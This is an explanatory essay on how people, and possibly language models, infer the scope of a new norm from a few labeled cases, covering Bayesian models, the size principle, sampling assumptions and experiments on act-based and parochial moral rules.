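# How people and language models learn a new norm from a few examples

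## What it takes to learn a norm from a few cases

Norm learning is working out which conduct a group accepts and which it does not. A norm is a standard that separates the two, and a group may share it or one person may hold it alone. People learn many norms that nobody states to them. For example, a newcomer to an online forum with no published rules wants to sell some shoes. The moderators list three posts they have removed, which advertised a photo editor, an accounting package and an antivirus program. The newcomer has to guess from these whether an advertisement for shoes would stay up.

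Each entry on the page is a labeled case, meaning a described act together with a verdict on it (here, "not allowed"). Many rules fit three such cases, including "no software advertisements", "no advertisements", and "no advertisements except for shoes". If all three posts contained links, "no links" fits as well. These rules differ in scope, the set of acts to which a norm applies. A fourth removed post would rule out some of them, but someone could still write another rule that fits all four posts and differs from the others on shoe advertisements.

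To learn a norm from a few cases, a learner must already have some relevant knowledge or assumptions. Cognitive scientists often model how people combine these with the cases as Bayesian inference, a method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Language models can also judge new cases after reading a few labeled ones, so researchers now compare them with Bayesian models too.

### Weighing candidate rules

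Suppose the newcomer considers only two rules, "no software advertisements" (the software rule) and "no advertisements" (the advertising rule). Each is a hypothesis, meaning a norm that could explain the labeled cases. Suppose also that 100 different posts could appear on the forum, that 40 of them are advertisements, and that 10 of those 40 advertise software. The newcomer has used other forums, where blanket bans on advertising were common, so the newcomer's priors, or starting probabilities, are 0.7 for the advertising rule and 0.3 for the software rule.

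Two more quantities complete the picture. The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the observed cases would be if that hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the learner has taken the cases into account. Bayes' rule connects them. With h for a hypothesis, X for the observed cases and a sum that runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration, it reads:

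P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) × P(h′)

Each hypothesis's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the total of these products for all the hypotheses so that the posteriors add up to one. A rule gets a higher posterior if it was more plausible to begin with or if it makes the cases less surprising. A rule that clashes with even one case has a likelihood of zero, so its posterior is also zero.

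The newcomer can decide about the shoes without settling on a single rule. The probability that a new post y is forbidden is the combined posterior of all the rules that cover it:

P(y is forbidden | X) = Σ P(h | X), summed over the hypotheses h that cover y

This calculation predicts whether a post is forbidden by averaging over hypotheses. The probability is 1 for another software advertisement, because both rules forbid it, and 0 for a question about gardening. The newcomer's judgments of those two posts would therefore tell us nothing about what they have inferred. Their judgment of the shoe advertisement would be informative, because only the advertising rule covers it. Before the newcomer sees any cases, the probability that the shoe advertisement is forbidden is 0.7.

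### The size principle

The likelihood depends on how the cases reached the learner. The removal page contains nothing but violations. Assume that each entry is equally likely to be any of the posts the rule covers. Then a particular software advertisement has a 1 in 10 chance of filling a given entry under the software rule, and a 1 in 40 chance under the advertising rule. If the entries are also independent of one another, their probabilities multiply, and for any rule that covers all n of them:

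P(X | h) = (1 / size of h)^n

This formula assumes that the examples are drawn from the cases the norm covers, which cognitive scientists call strong sampling. This assumption leads to the size principle, which is that among hypotheses that fit the examples, those that cover fewer cases gain more support with each example. The software rule covers a quarter as many cases as the advertising rule, so each removed software advertisement multiplies its odds over the advertising rule by four, and three multiply them by 64.

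After one example, the products are 0.3 × 1/10 = 0.03 for the software rule and 0.7 × 1/40 = 0.0175 for the advertising rule. Dividing 0.03 by their sum gives the software rule a probability of about 0.63. After three examples, the products are 0.3 × 1/1,000 and 0.7 × 1/64,000, and the software rule's probability rises to 0.965.

| Removed software advertisements seen | Software rule (strong sampling) | Shoe advertisement forbidden (strong sampling) | Software rule (weak sampling) | Shoe advertisement forbidden (weak sampling) |
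|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 0.035 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

As the list of removed advertisements grows and all of them are for software, the newcomer becomes more confident that an advertisement for shoes is fine. If the moderators were removing advertisements of every sort, the chance of three in a row being for software would be 1 in 64. Gureckis Lab, which offers students an interactive version of this calculation, calls such runs "suspicious coincidences". *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) gives a similar example with dice. A friend picks a die with somewhere between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could have done that, but the six-sided die is over 450 times as likely to have done it as the ten-sided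 one. The philosopher Shaun Nichols applies this reasoning to the scope of moral rules.

If the newcomer instead watches the front page, they see posts of every kind arrive and moderators take some down. Say the next three posts happen to advertise software, and moderators remove all three. This is weak sampling, in which cases arrive regardless of the norm and are then labeled. Each post had the same 1 in 100 chance of arriving under either rule, so the likelihoods are equal and the probabilities don't change. The software rule stays at 0.3, and the probability that a shoe advertisement breaks the norm stays at 0.7, whether the newcomer sees three such cases or thirty. Under weak sampling, a learner makes progress only by eliminating rules that don't fit the cases. One advertisement for garden furniture that stays up would rule out the advertising rule.

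The same three posts and verdicts can therefore support either a 3.5 percent or a 70 percent chance that the shoe advertisement is forbidden, depending on a fact about their origin that the posts don't contain.

Real removal pages fit neither assumption very well. One tireless seller may have written all three posts, in which case they amount to something closer to one example, and the software rule deserves 0.63. Or software sellers may simply post more than everyone else, so that their advertisements would fill the page under either rule. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, built a model for such doubts. In their version each observation is an informative draw from the true category with probability θ, and otherwise carries no information about which hypothesis is right. The likelihood of one case that fits the hypothesis becomes

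(1 − θ) / (number of all possible cases) + θ / (size of h)

Setting θ to 1 gives strong sampling, and setting it to 0 gives weak sampling. For the forum, the probability of the software rule rises to 0.93 after three examples when θ = 0.5, but only to 0.66 when θ = 0.1. A half-trusting newcomer therefore ends up close to a fully trusting one, and only a much more suspicious newcomer draws a much weaker inference.

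Two studies tested whether people reason this way. Navarro and his co-authors ran two experiments in which people made simple generalizations along a single dimension. Most participants' answers fitted a mixture of strong and weak sampling, with large differences between people. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) asked people to judge how far a property extends beyond the examples given. They followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but not consistently. Neither study concerned moral norms, but both give reason to treat the 0.965 in the table as the answer of an idealized learner with particular assumptions, not as a forecast of what any given newcomer will think.

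The size principle is also not enough on its own. The smallest rule that fits the removal page forbids only those three posts. It has size 3, so its likelihood is 1/27, which is 37 times that of the software rule. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, this absurd rule would have about 11 percent of the posterior after three examples. Only the prior makes such rules improbable. Much of what looks like learning from the cases is therefore knowledge the newcomer already had about what sort of rule forum moderators are likely to make.

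### The number game

The standard laboratory version of the newcomer's problem uses whole numbers in place of posts. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes this number game, in which a computer program accepts some numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. Participants see one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts, then rate how likely it is to accept each of 30 others. Strong sampling holds by design, since the instructions present the examples as random choices from the numbers the program accepts.

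Eight people rated numbers after seeing one or more examples. After a single example, 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 slightly above 9 and 17 slightly above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and other numbers near 0. "Even numbers" and "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" fitted those four examples just as well, but the participants' ratings followed neither rule. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which no simple rule picks out, ratings fell with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about two or three beyond the largest and smallest.

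The same calculation explains both patterns. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two from 2 to 64, so four examples favor the powers of two by a factor of (50/6)^4, or roughly 4,800. A single hypothesis has nearly all the posterior probability, so the averaged prediction is all-or-none. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the leading candidates are intervals of nearly equal size. "Between 16 and 23" contains eight numbers and "between 15 and 24" contains ten, so the examples favor the smaller interval by a factor of only about 2.4. The posterior probability is spread over many overlapping intervals, and averaging over them produces a gradual slope. The same learner can therefore appear to follow a rule on one set of examples and judge by similarity on another.

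Tenenbaum tested this with a model of 5,083 hypotheses, each a mathematical property or an interval. Its predictions matched the average ratings with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Without the size principle, hypotheses consistent with the examples were weighted only by their prior probabilities, and the fit fell to 0.74. The model still handled single examples well, but its predictions did not become more definite as examples accumulated. When he kept the size principle but dropped the averaging, so that the model always used the smallest consistent hypothesis, the fit fell to 0.47, and the predictions were far too confident after one example.

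The experiment had only eight participants, and the model had two adjustable parameters. *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* (2016) contains 272,700 yes-or-no responses from a similar experiment, which also show both rule-like generalization and generalization by distance. Tenenbaum found that people also generalize more narrowly after more examples when they learn invented words from photographs of objects. People who saw one Dalmatian labeled "blicket" were unsure how broadly the word applied, while those who saw three mostly applied it only to Dalmatians.

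Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tested the size principle more broadly in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*. They took ratings of how similar people find pairs of things, such as a zebra and a lion, and estimated how much each shared feature contributes to the rating. The size principle predicts that a feature counts for more when fewer things share it, and this held in nearly every dataset. The correlation between the size of a feature and its weight averaged −0.43 across 15 categories of everyday nouns and −0.42 across five sets of photographs. The strength of the effect varied a good deal, for reasons the two researchers could not identify. The same relationship can also arise without random sampling if people simply favor features whose members closely resemble one another, a point they credit to earlier work by Navarro and Perfors. Similarity ratings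 that fit the size principle therefore do not establish that people assume strong sampling.

All of this evidence concerns numbers, nouns and pictures. The number game isolates the inference because participants already know the candidate properties and have no stake in the answer. A norm learner often does have a stake, and also sees permitted acts along with forbidden ones without being told how the cases were chosen.

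### What a language model brings to the task

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It produces sentences by choosing one, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. It computes these probabilities with a network of simple units. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, and training sets them automatically.

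The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network an immense quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong. The resulting base model has absorbed information about a broad range of subjects. For a large model, that will include many forum rules and many arguments over them. In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalizes those they do not.

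Safety training is the part of post-training that shapes what a model will help with, what it will refuse and which values its answers reflect. Anthropic says it post-trained its model Claude Opus 5 to behave in line with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. During training, the company also keeps a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. Comparing the versions with and without safeguards could in principle separate the effect of safety training on a verdict from that of pretraining. Whichever contributes more, a finished model has already learned a great deal about which conduct is acceptable before it is given the forum's removal page.

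In-context learning is a change in a language model's behavior in response to examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it, without any change to its weights. For example, someone can paste in the three removed advertisements, mark each one "not allowed", and ask whether an advertisement for shoes is allowed. The model may well answer differently than it would have without the examples. The examples have no effect on a new conversation that does not include them, whereas further training changes the weights and so affects every later conversation. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a verdict may follow a page of text in which the model lists candidate rules and compares them.

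Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, gave the number game in this form to GPT-4, then a leading model. He showed it the example numbers and one test number, and recorded the probabilities it placed on answering "yes" and "no". He rescaled those probabilities to compare them with the human ratings Tenenbaum had collected, and found that GPT-4's judgments were quite different from people's. Ellis cautions that this difference does not make GPT-4 wrong, because there is no fact about whether 30 belongs to the same concept as 60. The same caution applies to norms. Until the moderators state their rule, nobody can mark a verdict on the shoe advertisement as correct or incorrect.

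Researchers can compare a language model's pattern of verdicts with two standards. One is an idealized learner, whose probability for the shoe advertisement falls from 0.37 after one example to 0.035 after three if the cases come from a removal page, and does not change if they come from the front page. The other is people, who follow that learner only some of the time. A match with either would not show how the model reaches its verdicts, since Bayesian models of cognition, as Navarro and colleagues point out, usually analyze the problem a learner faces without making claims about the mental process that solves it.

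## The view that people infer rules rationally from sparse evidence

Shaun Nichols and his collaborators think people work out the scope of moral rules much as Tenenbaum's participants worked out which numbers a program accepted. In *Rational rules*, Nichols (2021) uses this idea to explain why people tend to read a rule as forbidding them to cause an outcome but not to let it happen, and why they expect new rules to work the same way. He also uses it to explain why people assume they may do whatever no rule forbids, and why they take some moral claims to hold for everyone and others only for a particular group. He argues that people reach all these conclusions by general-purpose statistical inference, and that the conclusions are rational to that extent.

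### How a narrow reading can be rational

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, note that outside the law people seldom spell out a rule's full scope, and that when parents give young children explicit moral instruction, it is usually just "no!" or "don't!". Yet even three-year-olds have a subtle understanding of rules, sometimes after a single demonstration. Children don't need anyone to list the cases a rule doesn't cover, just as they can learn the word "dog" without hearing about everything that isn't a dog.

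Nichols first distinguishes two kinds of rule. An act-based rule forbids bringing about an outcome, while a consequence-based rule also forbids letting it happen or persist. Suppose a teacher in a park scolds a child for dropping a wrapper. The rule might be "don't drop litter", which is act-based, or "don't let there be litter", which the child would also break by walking past someone else's wrapper. The scolding fits both rules, because the act-based rule is nested inside the consequence-based one: anything that breaks the first also breaks the second.

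Under the size principle, an example that fits two rules lends more support to the one that covers fewer cases, which here is the act-based rule. Say the park offers 10 ways to drop litter and 30 ways to leave litter lying. The consequence-based rule covers all 40 cases and the act-based rule covers only the first 10, so each scolding for dropping litter multiplies the odds of the act-based rule by four. A child who began with no preference would give the act-based rule a probability of 0.8 after one scolding and about 0.98 after three. The child can infer that walking past litter is fine without being told, because the teacher would probably have scolded someone for it by now if it were an offense.

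The imbalance is probably greater in real life than in this park. A person causes very few things at any moment and fails to prevent a great many, so a rule against allowing an outcome could cover an enormous number of cases. May explains how Nichols extends the reasoning to the difference between intended and merely foreseen harm. A pupil might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or might set off a fire alarm knowing that the noise will make the classmate cry. A rule against only intended harm covers a subset of the cases covered by a rule against both.

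The argument depends on strong sampling, in which examples are drawn from the cases the rule covers. Scoldings seem to meet this condition, since adults scold children for breaking rules. But adults may find it easier to catch a child dropping a wrapper than ignoring one. If so, nearly all scoldings would be for dropping litter even under a consequence-based rule, and a child who realized this should draw a much weaker conclusion.

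### Training on acts, testing on omissions

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argued that the size principle could explain how children use scant and ambiguous evidence to learn rules narrower than utilitarian ones, which would tell people to minimize bad outcomes however they come about. Their experiments taught people new rules by example. As the psychologist Jonathan Baron describes the design in *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw sample violations in which someone did something that caused an outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other acts that caused similar outcomes, but not to failures to prevent the outcome. Participants learned that a rule covered omissions only when the sample violations included omissions.

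Participants could therefore learn a wide rule when the evidence supported one, but they didn't assume one. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single sample violation, in which an agent intentionally caused the outcome, was enough for participants to infer the narrower, act-based rule.

That speed is impressive, but it makes the result harder to interpret. In the park example, a learner who starts with no preference and uses the size principle gives the act-based rule a probability of 0.8 after one scolding. A learner who ignores the size principle but already believes that 80 percent of rules are act-based also gives it 0.8. Both would usually say that walking past litter is allowed. More examples would distinguish them, because only the learner using the size principle becomes more confident with each further scolding. That increase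 is hard to see in an experiment where learners settle on a rule after one example.

### Expectations about new rules

Ayars and Nichols asked where the prior might come from. They suggested that most of the rules people learn are act-based, and that people therefore come to expect new rules to be act-based too. They called this kind of learned expectation an overhypothesis, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. For example, someone who opens several bags of marbles and finds that each contains only one color learns to expect the same of other bags. If they then draw a single blue marble from a new bag, they can reasonably conclude that the rest are blue.

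If people's preference for act-based rules is an overhypothesis, a run of unusual rules should weaken it. Ayars and Nichols tested this in three studies:

- In one study, participants learned either three consequence-based rules or three act-based rules, and then learned a new rule. Those trained on the consequence-based rules more often concluded that the new one, too, forbade people to let something happen.
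- In another, participants learned either one consequence-based rule or three. Those who had learned three were more likely to take a new rule to be consequence-based too.
- In the last, participants read examples of either act-based laws or strict-liability laws, which hold people responsible even for accidents. Those who had read about strict liability were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

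These results show that people's expectations about rules can change within one experimental session. They are weaker evidence about how adults acquired the expectations they brought with them. If an adult has learned 1,000 rules, 900 of them act-based, and counts every rule equally, the probability that the next rule is act-based is about 0.90. Three consequence-based rules would lower it by less than half a percentage point, a change too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. Participants who shifted noticeably must have given each new rule far more weight than each rule they already knew, perhaps because they thought the new rules were informative about this particular rule-maker. Similarly, a person who meets three odd rules on one forum would expect a fourth odd rule there without changing their mind about rules in general.

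An innate preference for act-based rules could produce the same results if experience could override it. Children who grew up with mostly consequence-based rules would provide better evidence, because only the learning account predicts that they would lack the preference.

May questions whether narrow rules are as dominant as Nichols's account suggests. He argues that many wrongs involve neither violence nor theft, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes, missed apologies and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can explain how a child learns that such omissions are wrong, because a scolding for unwashed dishes immediately rules out any interpretation of the rule that covers only acts. But the more of these scoldings a child receives, the less reason they have to expect the next rule to be act-based. The overhypothesis therefore depends on how often children meet each kind of rule,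 which would have to be counted.

### Innate grammar and emotion

Nichols developed this account as an alternative to two established explanations of why people draw fine moral distinctions. One draws on Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little speech to learn a grammar from scratch and must be born with part of it. The legal scholar John Mikhail similarly argues that people have an innate moral grammar, because they distinguish reasonable from unreasonable risks and intended from foreseen harms even though hardly anyone teaches them to.

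This argument works only if the evidence available to children is too poor to support the distinctions they draw. Nichols replies that it is rich enough for a learner who attends to which violations adults point out and which they never mention. The park example shows how such a learner could conclude, without being told, that a rule covers only acts. But the child in the park already has both rules in mind and only has to choose one. To consider both rules, a child must be able to tell causing litter from leaving existing litter in place, and the size principle doesn't explain where that ability comes from. A nativist could give up the claim that the preference for act-based rules is innate and still hold that the concepts behind it are innate.

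Mikhail and Nichols also disagree about the origin of the principle that acts no rule mentions are permitted. May reports that both posit this principle, but that Mikhail treats it as part of the innate grammar and Nichols as something people can learn. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, taught some participants prohibitions and others permissions, then asked about acts the rules left open. People who had learned prohibitions tended to infer that everything else was allowed, while those who had learned permissions tended to infer that everything else was forbidden, though in two of the studies, with 114 and 49 participants, the permission learners' answers did not differ reliably from chance. Gaus and Nichols explain the pattern by pedagogical sampling, the assumption that a teacher chooses examples to be helpful. One participant reasoned that "if the Green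 barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that."

Participants who had learned both kinds of rule tended to assume that unmentioned acts were permitted, so the training doesn't explain everything. *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) also found that people were less inclined to assume this if the act could cause harm. Participants evidently brought some knowledge of harm to the task, whether learned or innate. Mikhail and Nichols later co-wrote *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023), a study of how adults and children fill such gaps in the rules.

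The other established explanation appeals to emotion. Most people would divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a stranger in front of it to save five. The emotional explanation is that pushing someone to their death provokes a stronger reaction. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, wrote versions of the two dilemmas with as little emotional force as possible and found a similar difference in people's judgments. Strong feeling therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Nichols and Mallon argue that rules explain the rest.

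Nichols thinks emotion matters too. In his earlier *Norms with feeling* (2002), he found that people treat disgusting violations, such as spitting at the table, more like moral violations than like breaches of convention. He argued that people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones partly by knowing what is prohibited and partly by how they feel about it. Statistical inference could determine which acts a rule covers, while emotion affects how seriously people take it.

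### Hibbles and Glerks

Norms differ in which people they cover as well as in which acts. Partington and colleagues call a norm parochial if it applies only to certain groups and inclusive if it applies to everyone. They mention the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. The rule that only cashiers may take money from the register is also parochial. A parochial norm covers a subset of the people its inclusive counterpart covers, so the size principle applies here too. Group size is also convenient to study because an experimenter can control it exactly.

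The three researchers told 480 adults about an island with roughly 100 inhabitants. In most versions, two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, lived there, and about 35 percent of each group wore ribbons. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labeled each "against the rule". Participants judged whether other individuals were breaking the rule, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group and a visitor to the island called a Zorg. They also stated the rule in their own words. Everyone then repeated the task with a different item of clothing, such as hats.

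Only the sampled group's share of the island's population varied. If Glerks are 20 percent of the islanders, seven Glerks and 28 Hibbles wear ribbons. If the rule covered everybody, four violators chosen at random would then all be Glerks about once in 1,500 tries. If Glerks are 80 percent, this would happen about 39 percent of the time. A learner who follows the size principle should therefore infer a parochial rule much more readily when the violators come from a minority.

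Partington and colleagues compared people's answers with those of a Bayesian model that started with equal probabilities for the two rules. The table shows how often people and the model applied the rule to the group that supplied no violations.

| Sampled group's share of the island | Unbiased model | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
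| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

Adults moved in the direction the model predicted. When they stated the rule themselves, 30 percent of their statements were inclusive in the 20 percent condition and 50 percent in the 80 percent condition. But they applied the rule to everyone on the island far more often than the unbiased model did, and Partington and colleagues call this difference an inclusive bias. Even with this bias, nearly three quarters of adults in the 20 percent condition exempted the other group.

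In the 20 percent condition, adults applied the rule to the visiting Zorg 42 percent of the time, more often than to the other group on the island. A choice between two rules doesn't explain this difference, because a rule for all islanders and their guests should cover both. Perhaps participants noticed that nobody had objected to the dozens of Hibbles wearing ribbons in plain view, whereas nobody had yet had a chance to object to the Zorg.

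The children's study had 120 participants, 30 at each age from five to eight, and used only the 20 and 80 percent conditions. The seven- and eight-year-olds resembled the adults. They confined the rule to the sampled group in 33 percent of usable trials when that group was a minority and in 18 percent when it was a majority. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone. They confined it to the sampled group in 8 percent of usable trials when that group was a minority and in 15 percent when it was a majority, so their judgments did not show the predicted effect.

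When the children put the rule into words, however, 45 percent of their statements were parochial in the minority condition and 31 percent in the majority condition. Partington and colleagues report that the younger children's statements also varied somewhat with group size. The age difference surprised the researchers, because children as young as three and a half use similar statistics to infer what someone likes. They suggest that children regard preferences as personal but expect other people to share a norm.

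### Group bias as a rival explanation

The island studies were a response to psychologists who trace parochial norms to a bias about groups. Steven Roberts and colleagues told children that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks another. Most children aged 3 to 12 said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries. Roberts and colleagues suggested that when members of a group regularly behave in some way, people more or less automatically disapprove of members who don't. Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes likewise proposed that children assume every norm applies only within some social category. Some researchers also argue that natural selection favored people who readily learned their own group's customs.

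Partington and colleagues reply that such a bias can't explain their results. Every version with two groups had the same group names and the same proportion of ribbon-wearers in each group, yet adults' and older children's judgments changed with group size. If thinking about a group were enough to make a norm parochial, the younger children should also have confined the rule to the sampled group, but they did the opposite.

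This is good evidence that people can learn parochial norms without a tribal bias, but it doesn't show that they have no such bias. As Partington and colleagues acknowledge, Roberts's participants heard general statements about what a group does, while theirs saw individual violations that somebody had labeled. Given general statements, older children are usually less parochial than younger ones, but on the island they were more so. The islanders were also strangers, so a study of Hibbles and Glerks can't show how children learn norms that divide their own group from its rivals.

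*Is children's norm learning rational?* (2021), by the same researchers, is a meta-analysis of 40 effects from earlier studies of 1,369 children aged 4 to 13. Earlier authors had looked for bias by comparing children's answers with chance. Partington and colleagues argue that the answers should be compared with whatever is most probable given the evidence, because a child who sees only Glerks break a rule has good reason to think it applies to Glerks. By that standard, the children were either about right or too inclusive.

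Their point about chance is sound, but the new standard depends on a model that assumes particular priors and a particular kind of sampling. With equal priors and violations from only one group, that model always favors the parochial rule, often overwhelmingly, so children could be fairly parochial and still count as inclusive compared with it.

Children can also learn who a norm covers by noticing whether people disagree about it. May describes an Australian child who thinks of July as a winter month and then hears people in films call it a summer month. She can conclude that whether July is a winter month depends on the hemisphere. *Rational learners and metaethics*, by Ayars and Nichols, reports several experiments in which people used consensus this way to judge whether a moral claim was universally true. Using this evidence requires no calculation about group size, so a realistic account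 of how people learn a norm's scope will need more than the size principle.

### Size principle or prior?

The island results allow a sharper test than the experiments on acts and omissions because they can distinguish inference from a preference people already had. A fixed prior for narrow or wide rules would have produced the same answers whether Glerks were a fifth or four fifths of the islanders. Adults' answers instead changed in the direction the size principle predicts.

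The adults' answers changed much less than this view predicts, though. Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason in a Bayesian way from a prior that favors inclusive rules, though they allow that the bias might instead enter after people weigh the evidence. We can check the first explanation by calculating the prior that would produce the adults' average answers. To give those answers after four independent examples, a learner would have to start out thinking an inclusive rule about 243 times as likely as a parochial one in the 20 percent condition, about 10 times as likely in the 50 percent condition, and a little over 2 times as likely in the 80 percent condition. The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so the prior should have been about the same in all three.

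The figures agree much better if people treated the four violations as roughly one piece of evidence. The starting odds for the inclusive rule would then be about 1.9, 1.3 and 1.2 to one. Discounting the examples this way would be reasonable, because a single video picked out all four violators in succession, and a viewer could suspect that its maker was looking only at Glerks. Navarro, Dry and Lee found a similar mixture of trust and suspicion when people generalized along a single dimension.

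Other explanations are possible, since large differences between people or careless answers would also flatten the averages. In the 20 percent condition, about 10 percent of adults denied that the rule covered even another ribbon-wearer from the sampled group. If that was because a fifth of all answers were coin flips, the model's prediction for the other group would rise from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent, still well below the 28 percent observed.

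The evidence therefore supports a weak form of the size principle for judgments about which people a norm covers. For acts and omissions, a prior for narrow rules explains the quick inference from a single violation as well as the size principle does, and Ayars and Nichols showed that experience can change such a prior. A study equivalent to the island study would show participants the same sample violations but vary how many opportunities people had to allow the outcome. The more opportunities people had, the more strongly participants should conclude that allowing it is permitted.

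People also seem to start out expecting a new rule to forbid a narrow range of acts but apply to a fairly wide range of people. A general preference for narrow rules would not produce that combination, but separate overhypotheses about acts and people could.

### Learning a rule and questioning it

Nichols calls this kind of learning rational because it fits the evidence. But the evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, and May points out that this isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. A child who sees adults punish only members of one minority for some act will learn a parochial rule through sound reasoning. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, an article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, makes the related argument that philosophers still have to give reasons for trusting their moral intuitions, even if sophisticated learning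 systems produce them.

May also doubts that statistical learning explains how adults change their minds. American attitudes toward gay people shifted within a few decades across many age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations. He thinks a large part of the reason is that people already loved and respected relatives and friends who later came out. They noticed that they could not consistently respect a daughter's relationship while rejecting others like it, and many resolved the conflict by becoming more accepting. They changed their views by checking whether their own judgments were consistent, without a new set of labeled violations to learn from.

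Baron raises a different objection, that people can ask what a moral rule is for. He agrees that narrow generalization makes perfect sense for arbitrary rules, and even for laws. But he thinks that once people know a moral rule's purpose, they can see where the rule falls short, much as a lawmaker closes a loophole. They can also see when a restriction serves no purpose, as when a law gives men but not women the right to vote. For example, a child may decide that her teacher objects to litter because someone could step on broken glass. She would then have a reason not to walk past a bottle that somebody else had smashed, even if she had only ever heard people scolded for dropping things.

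## The view that people learn weighted moral principles and group norms together

A child who has learned not to take other children's toys still has to learn how much she owes her brother compared with a stranger. The answer can depend on how much each of them stands to gain or lose, so she can't learn it from a list of forbidden acts. It also varies between societies, some of which regard hiring a relative as corrupt and others as a duty. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose that children learn these trade-offs by inferring how much weight the people around them give to a few general principles, such as care for family. In their account, children also use the same observations to infer how much weight a typical member of the group gives to each principle.

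Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' learner starts with the principles and has to estimate a numerical weight for each, whereas the newcomer to the forum and the child in the park had to choose among rules.

### How much another person counts

The model begins with welfare, a single number for how well off an outcome leaves someone. A selfish person ranks outcomes by their own welfare alone. Anyone else also takes account of other people's:

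U = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ α_j × welfare of person j

Here γ runs from 0, for someone who is completely selfish, to 1, for someone who ignores their own welfare. The weight α_j is how much the actor cares about person j. The three researchers call this utility recursive because one person's utility contains the utilities of others.

If people had to learn a separate α for everyone they met, they would have no idea how to treat a new cousin or a stranger. The model therefore calculates α from the actor's relationship to the other person:

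α_j = φ_j + Σ w_p, summed over the principles p that apply to person j

Three of the principles cover kin, members of the actor's group, and all people, and two more cover reciprocity. Direct reciprocity applies to people who cooperate with the actor personally, such as friends, and indirect reciprocity to members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends. γ equals 1 minus a separate weight on the self. The term φ_j stands for any feeling about person j that the principles don't explain, such as love or hatred.

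For example, suppose Maya puts no weight on herself, 0.5 on kin, 0.3 on her group and 0.2 on all people, and has no special attachments. A sibling who belongs to her group counts for 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0, an unrelated member counts for 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and an outsider counts for 0.2. If she can give either 10 units of welfare to an outsider or 3 to an unrelated member, the first option is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 to her and the second 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

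The model doesn't assume that Maya always picks the better option. The probability that she chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′))

where the sum runs over all her options and β is her sensitivity to differences in value. At β = 1 she helps the outsider with a probability of about 0.62. At β = 5, the value that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used in their simulations, the probability is about 0.92.

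### Working backward from choices

An observer who watches Maya can infer her weights by running this calculation in reverse. Suppose the observer thinks she has either the weights above or more insular ones, with 0.5 on kin, 0.45 on her group and 0.05 on all people. With the insular weights, the gift to the outsider would be worth 0.5 to her, and at β = 1 she would choose it about 27 percent of the time. If Maya makes that gift, the observer can use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the first set of weights from 0.5 to 0.70. After three such gifts, the probability would be 0.93.

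An observer learns the most from a choice when the candidate weights would lead to different decisions. If the outsider stood to gain 100 units instead of 10, Maya would almost certainly help the outsider with either set of weights, so the observer would learn almost nothing from her choice.

Maya may also have helped the outsider because they are friends. In the model, the learner can see who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but has to infer both kinds of reciprocity from behavior. Personal reciprocal relationships are rare under the model's prior, so the learner needs a fair amount of evidence before explaining a choice by friendship.

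### Learning about a group and its members at once

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that members of a group have similar weights, which vary around the group's average. The learner has to estimate this average along with each person's weights. This makes their model hierarchical Bayesian, meaning that it infers particular beliefs and the general pattern behind them at the same time.

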